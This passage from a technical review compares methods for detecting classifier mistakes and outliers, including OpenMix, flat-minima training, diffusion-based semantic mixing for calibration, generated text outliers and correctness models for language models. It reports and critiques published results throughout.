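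The reject class alone left AURC unchanged because it improved the ranking but lowered accuracy, and the two effects cancelled out. How much the reject class and the mixing each contribute to OpenMix depends on the network. On ResNet110, the reject class alone supplied most of the gain in FPR95 and about half of the gain in AUROC. On the WideResNet, it lowered FPR95 only from 30.15% to 30.05%, and adding the mixing lowered it to 22.08%.

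Strong mixing works best. When Zhu and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 20, which moves the mixing weights towards one half, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 95.1% and FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 35.7%. AUROC stayed at about 0.92.

### Does it need real outliers?

Zhu and colleagues' first argument for OpenMix is that outliers can serve as counterexamples. If a network relies on suits to recognise adults, an outlier that contains a suit but no adult could teach it that a suit isn't enough to identify an adult. But when they replaced the collected images with Gaussian noise, which contains no suits, OpenMix still clearly outperformed ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Counterexamples therefore can't be the only reason for the gain, though they may contribute, since real images worked better than noise.

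The noise result fits the paper's other explanation better. Ordinary training pushes the network toward full confidence on every image, so it gets few examples of inputs it should be unsure about, and mixing supplies them. The paper includes a proof for a simplified case in which the features of a class follow a bell curve and the mixed samples form two similar curves, shifted one standard deviation to either side. Adding the mixed samples raises the density of training samples at two standard deviations from the centre from 0.054 to 0.089. The proof covers only where the samples lie, not whether the network's confidence there becomes more reliable.

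The noise result is also useful in practice, because a hospital without a suitable collection of outliers could easily generate noise instead. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues found that noisy copies of training images didn't help with outlier detection.

### Damaged images and outliers

OpenMix did especially well on damaged CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over 15 types of damage at five strengths, the WideResNet's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 88.3%, its AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.904, and its FPR95 fell from 64.5% to 48.1%. About 560 mistakes per 10,000 images therefore pass the threshold, down from about 1,580. Some of the benefit may arise because the mixed images are themselves a kind of damaged image. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, AUROC rose by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

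Plain Outlier Exposure is still far better at detecting outliers. The table gives the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known-class images, averaged over six outlier sets.

| Known classes and network | Ordinary training | OpenMix | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 51.7% | 39.7% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 40.8% | 16.9% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 48.6% | 32.8% | 5.3% |
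| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 81.7% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77.5% | 68.9% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77.0% | 66.6% | 53.0% |

Zhu and colleagues present OpenMix as a unified method for both tasks. It improves on ordinary training in both, but someone who mostly expects unfamiliar inputs would do much better with Outlier Exposure.

### A competitor that generates nothing

The strongest reason for caution about OpenMix comes from the same group's work on flat minima. A flat minimum is a setting of the network's parameters at which the training loss is low and small changes to the parameters hardly raise it. The group's method, Flat Minima for Failure Prediction (FMFP), combines two existing techniques for finding flat minima.

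One of them, sharpness-aware minimisation, resembles an adversarial attack on the parameters $\theta$ instead of the pixels. At each step, it moves a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho \frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}\right).$$

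The other, stochastic weight averaging, averages the parameters from many points in the later part of training.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that AUROC often starts to fall late in training while accuracy is still rising. Stopping early would prevent the fall in AUROC but lose the later gains in accuracy. With FMFP, AUROC kept improving until the end of training. They suggest that a flat minimum widens the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions, because a correct prediction needs some margin to stay correct when the parameters change.

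The table gives AURC × 1,000 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Ordinary training | OpenMix | FMFP | OpenMix and FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 9.52 | 6.31 | 5.33 | 3.94 |
| WideResNet | 4.76 | 2.32 | 2.28 | 1.70 |
| DenseNet | 5.66 | 4.68 | 4.09 | 3.58 |

FMFP beat OpenMix on all three networks without using any outliers or mixed images, and did so again on CIFAR-100. Its lead on the WideResNet is negligible, and OpenMix had the lower FPR95 there (22.1% compared with 25.2%), the higher accuracy (97.2% compared with 96.6%) and the better AUGRC (0.0018 compared with 0.0020, calculated as before). On ResNet110, FMFP had the better AUGRC.

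OpenMix did better when some classes were rare. In one version of CIFAR-10, the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. With a standard correction for unequal class sizes, AURC × 1,000 was 62.1. Adding FMFP lowered it to 47.8, and adding OpenMix lowered it to 38.1. OpenMix also did best on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. Extra images may help more when a network has few examples of some classes, though this experiment doesn't establish the reason.

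Combining the two methods gave the best AURC on every network in the table, 12% to 26% below that of FMFP alone, so mixed samples provide a benefit that flat minima don't. With the WideResNet, however, most of the extra benefit came from making fewer mistakes, since adding mixed samples raised accuracy from 96.6% to 97.3% but AUROC only from 0.957 to 0.959.

### Work since OpenMix

OpenMix needs outliers, and a video classifier may have no suitable collection of them. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead makes training samples from the classifier's own features. The classifier recognises human actions from two inputs, the video and a record of how its pixels move. Each input has its own network, which turns it into a list of features, and the method swaps $n$ features between the two lists. It draws $n$ from between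 32 and 256, and sets the target to $1 - n/256$ for the true class and $n/256$ for a reject class. Swapping 64 features, for example, gives 0.75 for the true class and 0.25 for "reject". As in OpenMix, the classifier ignores the reject class at test time.

Liu and colleagues report improvements over the best earlier methods of up to 9.6% in AURC, 1.6% in AUROC and 15.5% in FPR95. The swapped features don't account for all of this, because the method also penalises the classifier when its overall confidence is lower than its confidence from one input alone. Such drops were more common among wrong predictions, so removing them could remove a useful warning sign. If the classifier's confidence is 0.8 from the video alone and 0.5 overall, it can avoid the penalty by raising the 0.5 or lowering the 0.8. Liu and colleagues expect it to learn to lower its confidence from the unreliable input, but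 the penalty doesn't favour either solution.

Liu and colleagues' tests also give some independent evidence on mixing known classes. Compared with ordinary training, Mixup improved AURC on two of four video datasets and RegMixup on one. They cite *OpenMix* for the claim that Outlier Exposure fails at detecting mistakes, but did not retest the method themselves.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) present SURE+, a method that uses no outliers in training. It seeks flat minima through sharpness-aware training and parameter averaging, and it mixes samples using RegMixup and a variant of PixMix, which blends images with fractals and similar patterns. They tested it on CIFAR-100 with outliers added to the test set, counting both accepted outliers and accepted misclassifications as errors. Lower values are again better.

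| Training | Accuracy | Error area × 1,000, similar outliers | Error area × 1,000, dissimilar outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 202 | 368 |
| RegMixup | 79.4% | 184 | 399 |
| SURE+ without the PixMix variant | 80.8% | 182 | 368 |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 173 | 314 |

The PixMix variant improved both results even though the network was already trained to find flat minima, which is consistent with the gain from combining OpenMix and FMFP. RegMixup alone helped with outliers similar to the known classes but hurt with dissimilar ones. This comparison includes neither OpenMix nor Outlier Exposure, so it doesn't show which method is best overall.

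Li and colleagues also propose a repair that requires no new training. If mistakes and outliers need different rules, a system can use a separate score and threshold for each and accept a prediction only if it passes both. For the network with ordinary training, using an outlier score alongside the maximum softmax score lowered the error area, at best, from 368 to 313 with dissimilar outliers and from 202 to 196 with similar ones.

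These figures are optimistic because the calculation picks the best pair of thresholds on the test data, so it can never do worse than the softmax score alone. In a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as outliers and then applied them to handwritten digits. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of known-class images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. F1 was 24.4 (out of 100) with the softmax score alone, 24.9 with the outlier score alone and 26.0 with both.

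## Can generated ambiguous examples teach calibrated confidence?

Most image datasets give each picture a one-hot label, which is a target of 1 for one class and 0 for all the others. These labels don't record whether a picture is ambiguous. If an annotator chooses "cat" for an animal that could equally be a dog, the picture gets the same label as a clear photograph of a cat, and training pushes the network towards the same certainty on both.

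In *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap with generated pictures of cat-dog hybrids and similar mixtures, each with a target that reflects how ambiguous it is. They consider it infeasible to collect enough real images of this kind. They aim to improve calibration, so any benefit for flagging mistakes needs separate evidence.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which leaves the network as it is and divides its raw scores by one number $T$, the temperature:

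$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j(x)/T)}.$$

The usual procedure is to choose the temperature $T$ that minimises classification loss on labelled validation images. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. For raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the maximum softmax score is 0.61 at $T = 1$ and 0.43 at $T = 2$, and the predicted class stays the same.

A single temperature can't correct a network that is overconfident on dark photographs and underconfident on bright ones. But fitting one takes almost no compute, so a method that generates more than a hundred thousand images should at least do better.

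### Mixup's uneven record

Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, produces soft targets with little computation. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-50 from 3.75% to 2.86% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.59% to 8.68% on CIFAR-100. But it raised the ECE of a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 from 3.61% to 6.87%. After temperature scaling, both networks had a higher ECE on CIFAR-10 with Mixup than with ordinary training.

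Luo and colleagues blame the images. A half-and-half blend of a cat and a dog looks like a double exposure rather than an ambiguous animal, so what the network learns from it may not carry over to real photographs.

The choice of pairs may matter too. *CalibrateMix* (2025) deals with classifiers that learn partly from pseudo-labels, a network's own guesses about unlabelled images. It advises against blending two difficult images or two pseudo-labelled ones, because both labels could be wrong.

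### How semantic mixing works

Luo and colleagues' method, Calibration-aware Semantic Mixing (CSM), blends the classes before the image exists. It uses a diffusion model that can draw an image of a requested class:

1. Pick two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", and draw the random noise from which the diffusion model starts.
2. Generate eight images from this same noise, with requests that range from all cat to all dog.
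3. Estimate how far each finished image resembles either class, and use the estimate as its soft label.
4. Train the classifier on real images with one-hot labels together with generated images with soft labels. On CIFAR, there are two generated images for each real one.

The noise largely fixes the layout, so the animal stays in the same place while its features change. An image from the middle of the series shows one animal with traits of both classes.

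Step 3 is necessary because the appearance doesn't change evenly with the request. A request for half cat and half dog may produce an almost complete cat. CSM therefore passes each image through CLIP, a network trained on a very large collection of captioned images, which turns it into a list of features $E(x)$. If $P_{\text{cat}}$ and $P_{\text{dog}}$ are the average features of real cats and dogs, the image's position between them is

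$$\lambda_E = \frac{(E(x) - P_{\text{dog}}) \cdot (P_{\text{cat}} - P_{\text{dog}})}{\|P_{\text{cat}} - P_{\text{dog}}\|^2},$$

which is 0 at the dog average and 1 at the cat average. The new label for "cat" is

$$\lambda = \sigma\big(s\,(\lambda_E - \tfrac{1}{2})\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

Suppose the request was for an even mix of dog and cat, but the features lie 80% of the way from dog to cat. With $s = 4$, the setting for CIFAR-10, the label is $\sigma(4 \times 0.3) = \sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$ for "cat" and 0.23 for "dog". With $s = 2.3$, the setting for CIFAR-100, it is 0.67 for "cat" and 0.33 for "dog".

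The scale $s$ corrects individual labels and also affects the trained network's overall confidence. Even an image exactly at the cat average gets only 0.88 for "cat" with $s = 4$, and 0.76 with $s = 2.3$. Luo and colleagues found that a larger $s$ makes the network more overconfident and a smaller one makes it more underconfident. They chose $s$ using validation images, so it works much like a temperature.

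The classifier's loss on generated images is the squared difference between its probabilities and the soft label. Luo and colleagues prefer this to the usual cross-entropy because neighbouring images in a series can be hard to tell apart. Suppose two of them have targets of 0.9 and 0.6 for "cat", but the network can make its outputs differ by at most 0.1. The squared loss is lowest at 0.80 and 0.70, each 0.1 from its target. Cross-entropy is lowest at about 0.815 and 0.715, slightly closer to the more certain label. Focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, shifts the outputs towards the less certain one.

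### How much calibration improves

The table gives ECE in percent for a ResNet-50, before and after temperature scaling ("TS"). RankMixup is a version of Mixup that relies more on the order of the mixed images' confidences than on the exact labels.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with TS | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.75 | 0.97 | 13.59 | 2.93 |
| Mixup | 2.86 | 1.37 | 8.68 | 2.14 |
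| RegMixup | 2.76 | 0.98 | 5.50 | 1.98 |
| RankMixup | 2.59 | 0.57 | 3.46 | 1.49 |
| CSM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

CSM lowered ECE from 3.75% to 0.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.59% to 1.29% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it lowered ECE from 9.10% to 1.32% and raised accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%. CALS, a form of label smoothing that generates no images, came closest on ImageNet, with an ECE of 1.46%.

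Temperature scaling alone achieves about 87% of CSM's improvement on both CIFAR sets. The columns with temperature scaling are the fairer comparison, because $s$ already adjusts CSM's overall confidence to validation data. CSM still leads there, but RankMixup is close behind and does better with a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100 (1.10% against 1.46%).

Luo and colleagues also changed one part of CSM at a time, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. (The first row comes from their main results, since the baseline in this experiment repeats the figures for a ResNet-101.)

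| Added images | Their labels | Loss on them | ECE | ECE with TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.59 | 2.93 |
| Generated, one class each | One-hot | Squared | 10.84 | 2.48 |
| Generated hybrids | The requested blend | Squared | 5.20 | 3.33 |
| Generated hybrids | Re-estimated with CLIP | Squared | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Generated hybrids | Re-estimated with CLIP | Cross-entropy | 2.47 | 2.47 |
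| Mixup | The mixing weight | Cross-entropy | 8.68 | 2.14 |
| Mixup | The mixing weight | Squared | 2.49 | 2.49 |

Extra images with one-hot labels hardly help, leaving expected calibration error (ECE) at 10.84%. The hybrid images also need good labels. When the label is the blend of classes requested from the generator, ECE after temperature scaling is 3.33%, worse than with no added images. Re-estimated labels on the same kind of images lower it to 1.29%.

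The last two rows cast doubt on the explanation that Mixup calibrates badly because its images look unnatural. If they differ only in the loss, changing it lowers Mixup's ECE from 8.68% to 2.49%. This is 90% of the reduction that CSM achieves over ordinary training, without a diffusion model or CLIP. But the advantage disappears after temperature scaling, so the squared loss seems to correct the overall level of confidence, while the realistic hybrids add something further.

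### Equal amounts of data

CSM's classifier normally sees three times as many images per epoch as an ordinarily trained one, and takes 4.3 hours to train instead of 2.6. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the same number of images for every method. CSM's ECE rose to 0.91%, and its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 95.0%, slightly below ordinary training. Focal calibration loss, which uses no generated data, had an ECE of 0.76% and an accuracy of 95.4%. After temperature scaling, CSM again had the lower ECE, at 0.41% against 0.76%.

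These differences are small. Even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Luo and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between training runs, so either ranking could be due to chance.

### Knowledge from outside the training set

Even with equal numbers of images, CSM has more information than the methods it is compared with, because only CSM uses a pretrained diffusion model and CLIP. Using CLIP doesn't guarantee better results. When Luo and colleagues labelled the generated images with CLIP's probabilities for all 100 classes, accuracy fell to 66.6% and ECE rose to 52.8%. But the experiments don't show how much of CSM's gain depends on CLIP, because they include no version of CSM whose features come only from CIFAR images.

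On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, ordinary training reached 70.4% accuracy with an ECE of 20.5%, and CSM reached 86.2% with an ECE of 3.7%. Some of this gain may come from the diffusion model's training data. Luo and colleagues do not mention retraining the model on the unbalanced set, and if it had learned from the full CIFAR-10, it could supply images like those the other methods lacked.

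Training on generated images can also fail to affect how a network classifies real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that a network can distinguish photorealistic generated images from real photographs with very high confidence, even when people can't. One experiment trained a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. The network learned both sets of labels, so it did well on generated images and badly on real ones.

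CSM could have a milder form of this problem. Every soft label belongs to a generated image and every one-hot label to a real one, so a network could learn to be unsure only about generated images. The lower ECE on real test images shows that this didn't fully happen, but it doesn't show that the network is less confident on ambiguous real photographs in particular.

### Are the soft labels right?

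The true probability that a generated hybrid is a cat is unknown. In a simulation with simple numerical inputs, researchers can set the class probabilities themselves, so *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) uses such data to measure calibration precisely. For generated pictures, the closest substitute for known probabilities is people's judgments.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) did this for handwritten digits in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They used Ambiguous-MNIST, a dataset in which a generative model creates images by blending the internal codes of two digits, and a classifier's probabilities serve as the labels. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether an image showed each of the ten digits. Each image received about six sets of answers.

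The most popular answer differed from the original label for about 33% of the generated digits, compared with about 3% in MNIST. The researchers then trained small networks on three kinds of label. These are the results for LeNet, an early convolutional network, on digits about which the annotators disagreed:

| Training labels | Agreement with people's top answer | KL divergence from people's answers |
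|---|---|---|
| Original, from a classifier | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| People's top answer, one-hot | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| People's answers as soft labels | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Testing against the original labels would have hidden the problem, because the first network's predictions matched them 88.0% of the time. Its confidence was also only weakly related to human doubt. In a larger fully connected network, the correlation between confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.10 with the original labels and −0.72 with human soft labels.

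Networks trained on people's answers should match people's answers better, so some of this advantage is unsurprising. Pavlovic and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple digits, small networks and this way of generating labels. CSM's CLIP-based labels may be better, but no human checked them. Choosing $s$ for good calibration on validation images can correct the labels' average certainty without making the individual labels right.

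### Generated medical images

Work on medical images suggests that the result depends on the generator. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models*, trained seven networks to recognise five kinds of abnormality, then continued training the networks' last layers on 10,000 generated X-rays. An older generator, CoRPA, draws a whole new X-ray from a changed list of findings, while their own generator, CARPA, edits a real X-ray so that the patient's lungs and skeleton stay in place. They report that training on CARPA's images gave better calibration on real X-rays than training on CoRPA's.

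The generated X-rays have definite labels for each finding, not soft ones, so better calibration doesn't always require ambiguous examples. Training another version for equally long on real X-rays would help show whether the generated images improve calibration more than extra training on real ones.

*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) compares classifiers trained only on generated images with classifiers trained on real ones. The classifiers trained on generated images were better calibrated for some diseases but tended to overestimate the patient's risk on other tasks. Doctors who use a risk threshold to decide on follow-up examinations could then order unnecessary ones.

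### Does better calibration help to flag mistakes?

Zhu and colleagues tested several popular calibration methods on this point, including Mixup, focal loss and label smoothing. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 with a slightly smaller number, such as 0.95, and spreads the rest over all the classes. They confirmed that the methods improved calibration. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions.

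| Test set and network | Ordinary | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.901 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.836 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.931 | 0.899 | 0.828 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.849 | 0.846 | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.861 |

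AUROC fell in 17 of the 18 cases. Label smoothing did the most damage. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it left accuracy at 95.9% but more than tripled AURC × 1,000, from 4.8 to 17.2. AURC exaggerates the effect of confident mistakes, but AUGRC, calculated from accuracy and AUROC, also doubled, from 0.0035 to 0.0073. Focal loss did less damage. With the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, it cut ECE from 8.00% to 1.35%, while AUROC barely changed and AURC × 1,000 rose from 66 to 70.

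Mixup's harm is less uniform. It lowered FPR95 in five of the six settings, so a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions let through a slightly smaller share of mistakes in those settings. But its lower AUROC means other mistakes moved up the ranking.

To explain such results, Zhu and colleagues split the error of a network's probabilities into two parts. Let $S$ be the stated probability, $Q$ the true probability for an individual input, and $C$ the average of $Q$ over all inputs with the same $S$. With a suitable measure of distance $d$,

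$$\mathbb{E}[d(S, Q)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S, C)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C, Q)]}_{\text{grouping}}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives 100 photographs a confidence of 0.8. Its true chance of being right is 0.98 on half of them and 0.62 on the other half. The average is 0.8, so the calibration error is zero. The grouping error, measured as a squared difference, is 0.18², or about 0.03. Because the easy and hard photographs have the same confidence, no confidence threshold can separate them.

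Calibration methods often lower confidence on all training images. Zhu and colleagues found that this also lowers confidence in correct predictions and can erase differences between easy and hard images. Label smoothing sets the same target for a clear image of a cat and an ambiguous one, so it doesn't teach the network to distinguish them.

However, a method can improve both calibration and ranking. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, OpenMix improved AUROC and lowered ECE from 3.8% to 2.7%. FMFP, which generates no samples, lowered ECE to 0.5% and raised AUROC from 0.901 to 0.941. But the method with better calibration isn't always better at ranking. On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet, OpenMix had a lower ECE than FMFP (3.2% against 5.8%) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.891 against 0.899).

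### The missing test of semantic mixing

Luo and colleagues report AUROC for outliers, but no AUROC, FPR95 or AURC for ordinary mistakes. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, CSM reached an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.867 for temperature scaling.

CSM may flag mistakes better than label smoothing because its targets differ from image to image and its hybrids lie between known classes, where Chow's rule would reject inputs. But CSM also spreads the network's highest confidence values more evenly below 1. If that lowers confidence more for correct predictions than for wrong ones, mistakes become harder to find.

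CSM could improve AUGRC even if its confidence scores ranked correct predictions above errors less reliably, because it also raises accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 78.8%. If ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.85, CSM's could fall to about 0.83 before its AUGRC became worse than ordinary training's. A drop of this size is possible, since label smoothing lowered AUROC by 0.7 to 2.5 points on the same dataset.

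Luo and colleagues could measure how well confidence ranks mistakes without new training, because they could calculate AUROC and AURC from the same test results as ECE. Including the network trained on Mixup images with the squared loss would also show whether training on realistic hybrids improves this ranking more than training on Mixup images does.

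## Does the approach carry over to text classifiers and language models?

Most of the image methods depend on pixel values that can change by small amounts. An attack can raise a pixel by 0.02, and Mixup can blend images of an ape and a bear in a ratio of 70 to 30. Words can't be adjusted or blended in this way, and replacing a single word, such as "good" with "bad", can reverse the correct label of a review. Researchers can still alter the vectors that a network uses to represent words, but nobody can read the result to check its label.

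A language model can write plausible text on request, such as film reviews or maths problems, which can act as outliers for a text classifier. Its wrong answers to questions can also serve as training data for a detector of its own mistakes.

### Outliers written to order

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) covers two classification tasks. One is sorting reader comments on news sites, from the Civil Comments dataset, into toxic and non-toxic. The other is sorting chatbot exchanges from the BeaverTails dataset into safe ones and ones that involve unethical but non-violent behaviour, such as cheating in a test.

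The researchers generated the outliers with a large language model, Llama 3 70B. For subjects close to the known texts, they gave the model real labelled examples and asked for related texts, such as five film reviews. For distant subjects such as maths, they first asked for ten problems, then used problems of this kind as examples in a second prompt and asked for new ones with solutions. Finally, they removed invalid, repetitive, very short and very long texts.

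They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-2, to classify texts as "Positive" (harmless), "Negative" (harmful) or "Neutral" (outliers). "Neutral" is a reject class, and its probability serves as the outlier score. Most training sets had 6,000 texts, divided about equally among the classes.

For the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the table gives the share of real outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known texts. "Best other score" is the best of the energy score and two variants of it. The last column is for a classifier trained on real outliers from the same source as the test outliers.

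| Known texts | Test outliers | Maximum softmax | Best other score | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | School maths (GSM8K) | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Python problems (MBPP) | 100.0% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 92.8% | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
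| BeaverTails | School maths | 91.4% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| BeaverTails | Python problems | 98.6% | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 92.5% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 93.4% | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Generated outliers did better than every score-based method on all eight pairs, but the comparison favours them because the prompts described the test outliers. For example, a classifier to be tested on film reviews was trained on generated ones, and the maths prompt specified the symbols that mark the final answer in GSM8K. The score-based methods had no such information. The results therefore show that generated text can largely replace collected text when someone already knows which outliers to expect.

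One experiment comes closer to testing how a classifier handles unexpected inputs. A classifier trained on generated maths problems and generated statements about minorities accepted none of the Python problems. This is encouraging, but code looks so unlike a reader's comment that it should be among the easier unexpected inputs to reject.

The third class can also harm the classifier's main task. With sexual content, drugs and weapons as the outliers, accuracy on the known BeaverTails texts was 68.9%, down from 83.5% for the ordinary two-class model. Abbas and colleagues also tried keeping the two-class model unchanged and using a separate detector for outliers. On Civil Comments, this kept accuracy at 92.0% and worked about as well as adding a third class, accepting 8.1% of the film reviews and 14.5% of the ToxiGen statements. On this evidence, a separate detector is safer.

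### Which errors does the "Neutral" class catch?

In their selective-classification tests, Abbas and colleagues mixed known texts with outliers. A two-class Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters made all the predictions, and only the score used to withhold them varied. Their own score was the "Neutral" probability from a second, three-class Llama-2 of the same size. These are the areas under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better:

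| Known texts and outliers | Maximum softmax | Energy | DICE | "Neutral" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, ToxiGen | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Civil Comments, film reviews | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.176 | 0.092 |
| BeaverTails, sexual content, drugs and weapons | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.173 |
| BeaverTails, discrimination and hate speech | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.155 |

The plain softmax score did better on both BeaverTails pairs, even though it found fewer outliers. With sexual content, drugs and weapons, it had removed 27% of the outliers at a coverage of 0.8, compared with 44% for the "Neutral" probability. Abbas and colleagues say that the softmax score mistakenly removed many known texts on which the classifier had low confidence. But in selective classification, removing those texts is a mistake only if the classifier would have labelled them correctly, and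 the softmax score's lower area suggests that the classifier would often have been wrong. The "Neutral" class is trained to recognise unfamiliar subjects, not familiar texts that the classifier mislabels. Such mistakes are more common on BeaverTails, where the 13-billion-parameter two-class model was 83.5% accurate, than on Civil Comments, where it was 92.0% accurate.

The researchers also looked at 145 missed outliers, which were ToxiGen statements that the three-class model had failed to label "Neutral". The model still classified 111 of them correctly as toxic or non-toxic, so only 34 would have misled someone who just wanted to know whether the text was toxic. Separately, the model misclassified 10.7% of the Civil Comments texts, which belong to the known classes. Abbas and colleagues report no AUROC for telling these mistakes from correct predictions, though they could calculate it by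 leaving the outliers out of the same test.

Another experiment used outliers as a proxy for likely mistakes. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. The one in this experiment picked the better answer in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of those involving code or maths. A small added detector, trained on generated text, distinguished chat from code and maths with 94.8% accuracy. Discarding the code and maths comparisons it flags would remove many wrong judgments, but also many of the 58% that were right.

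### Training on a model's own answers

A language model that answers questions has no fixed list of classes, but each answer is still right or wrong. An auxiliary detector can learn to predict which, and this kind of detector is often called a correctness model. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect questions with known answers, or tasks that a program can check.
2. Let the language model answer each question, once or many times.
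3. Mark each answer right or wrong.
4. Train a classifier to predict the mark from the question and the answer, or from the question alone.
5. In use, withhold answers with a low predicted probability of being right.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed an early version in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had language models of up to 52 billion parameters answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", which is equivalent to a soft label of 0.67. An extra output learned to predict this fraction from the question alone.

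Training a detector on a language model's own answers avoids much of the shortage of errors that limits detectors for image classifiers. The model can answer questions that were not in its training data, and existing answer keys or programs can mark the answers. If it is right 80% of the time on 10,000 questions, sampling 30 answers to each will produce 60,000 errors, although 30 answers to one question are less useful for training than answers to 30 different questions. These are also real errors, so they represent the model's mistakes in use as long as the questions resemble those that users will ask.

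### How well correctness models work

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one detector on the answers of eight language models. The models wrote free-form answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and another language model marked them against the answer key. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to answer "yes" or "no" when given the question, the name of the answering model and its full answer. The probability of "yes" is the confidence score. Each of the eight models contributed about 10,000 marked answers, and the tests used about 3,500 other questions.

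The first column gives results for asking the answering model whether its own answer is right, and the second gives results for a detector trained only on that model's answers. Neither Phi-3-mini nor Qwen3-32B was among the eight models in the general detector's training data.

| Answering model | Own judgment, ECE and AUROC | Specific detector | General detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 20.0%, 0.584 | – | 2.5%, 0.849 |
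| Phi-3-mini | 4.2%, 0.643 | 2.6%, 0.853 | 1.7%, 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.4%, 0.861 | 2.2%, 0.876 | 2.9%, 0.877 |

The AUROC comparison is fair because the detector never changes the answers. Most of the gain comes simply from training on marked answers. On the eight models used to train it, the general detector's AUROC was on average another 0.041 higher than the specific detectors', but it was also trained on eight times as many marked answers as any one of them. With errors limited to 5%, Llama3-70B could answer 30.0% more questions using the general detector than using its own confidence.

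Giving the general detector the chosen letter along with the question raised its accuracy by about seven percentage points, presumably because Qwen3-8B can often pick the right letter itself. Adding the full wording of the answer raised accuracy further, so the way a model phrases an answer also helps identify some of its mistakes.

Training on several models seems to help a detector transfer to new ones. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a similar detector, with an AUROC of 0.863, that works on thirteen models absent from its training, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The paper reports that training on several models instead of one raised AUROC on unseen models by 0.12 to 0.21.

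### Transfer to new subjects

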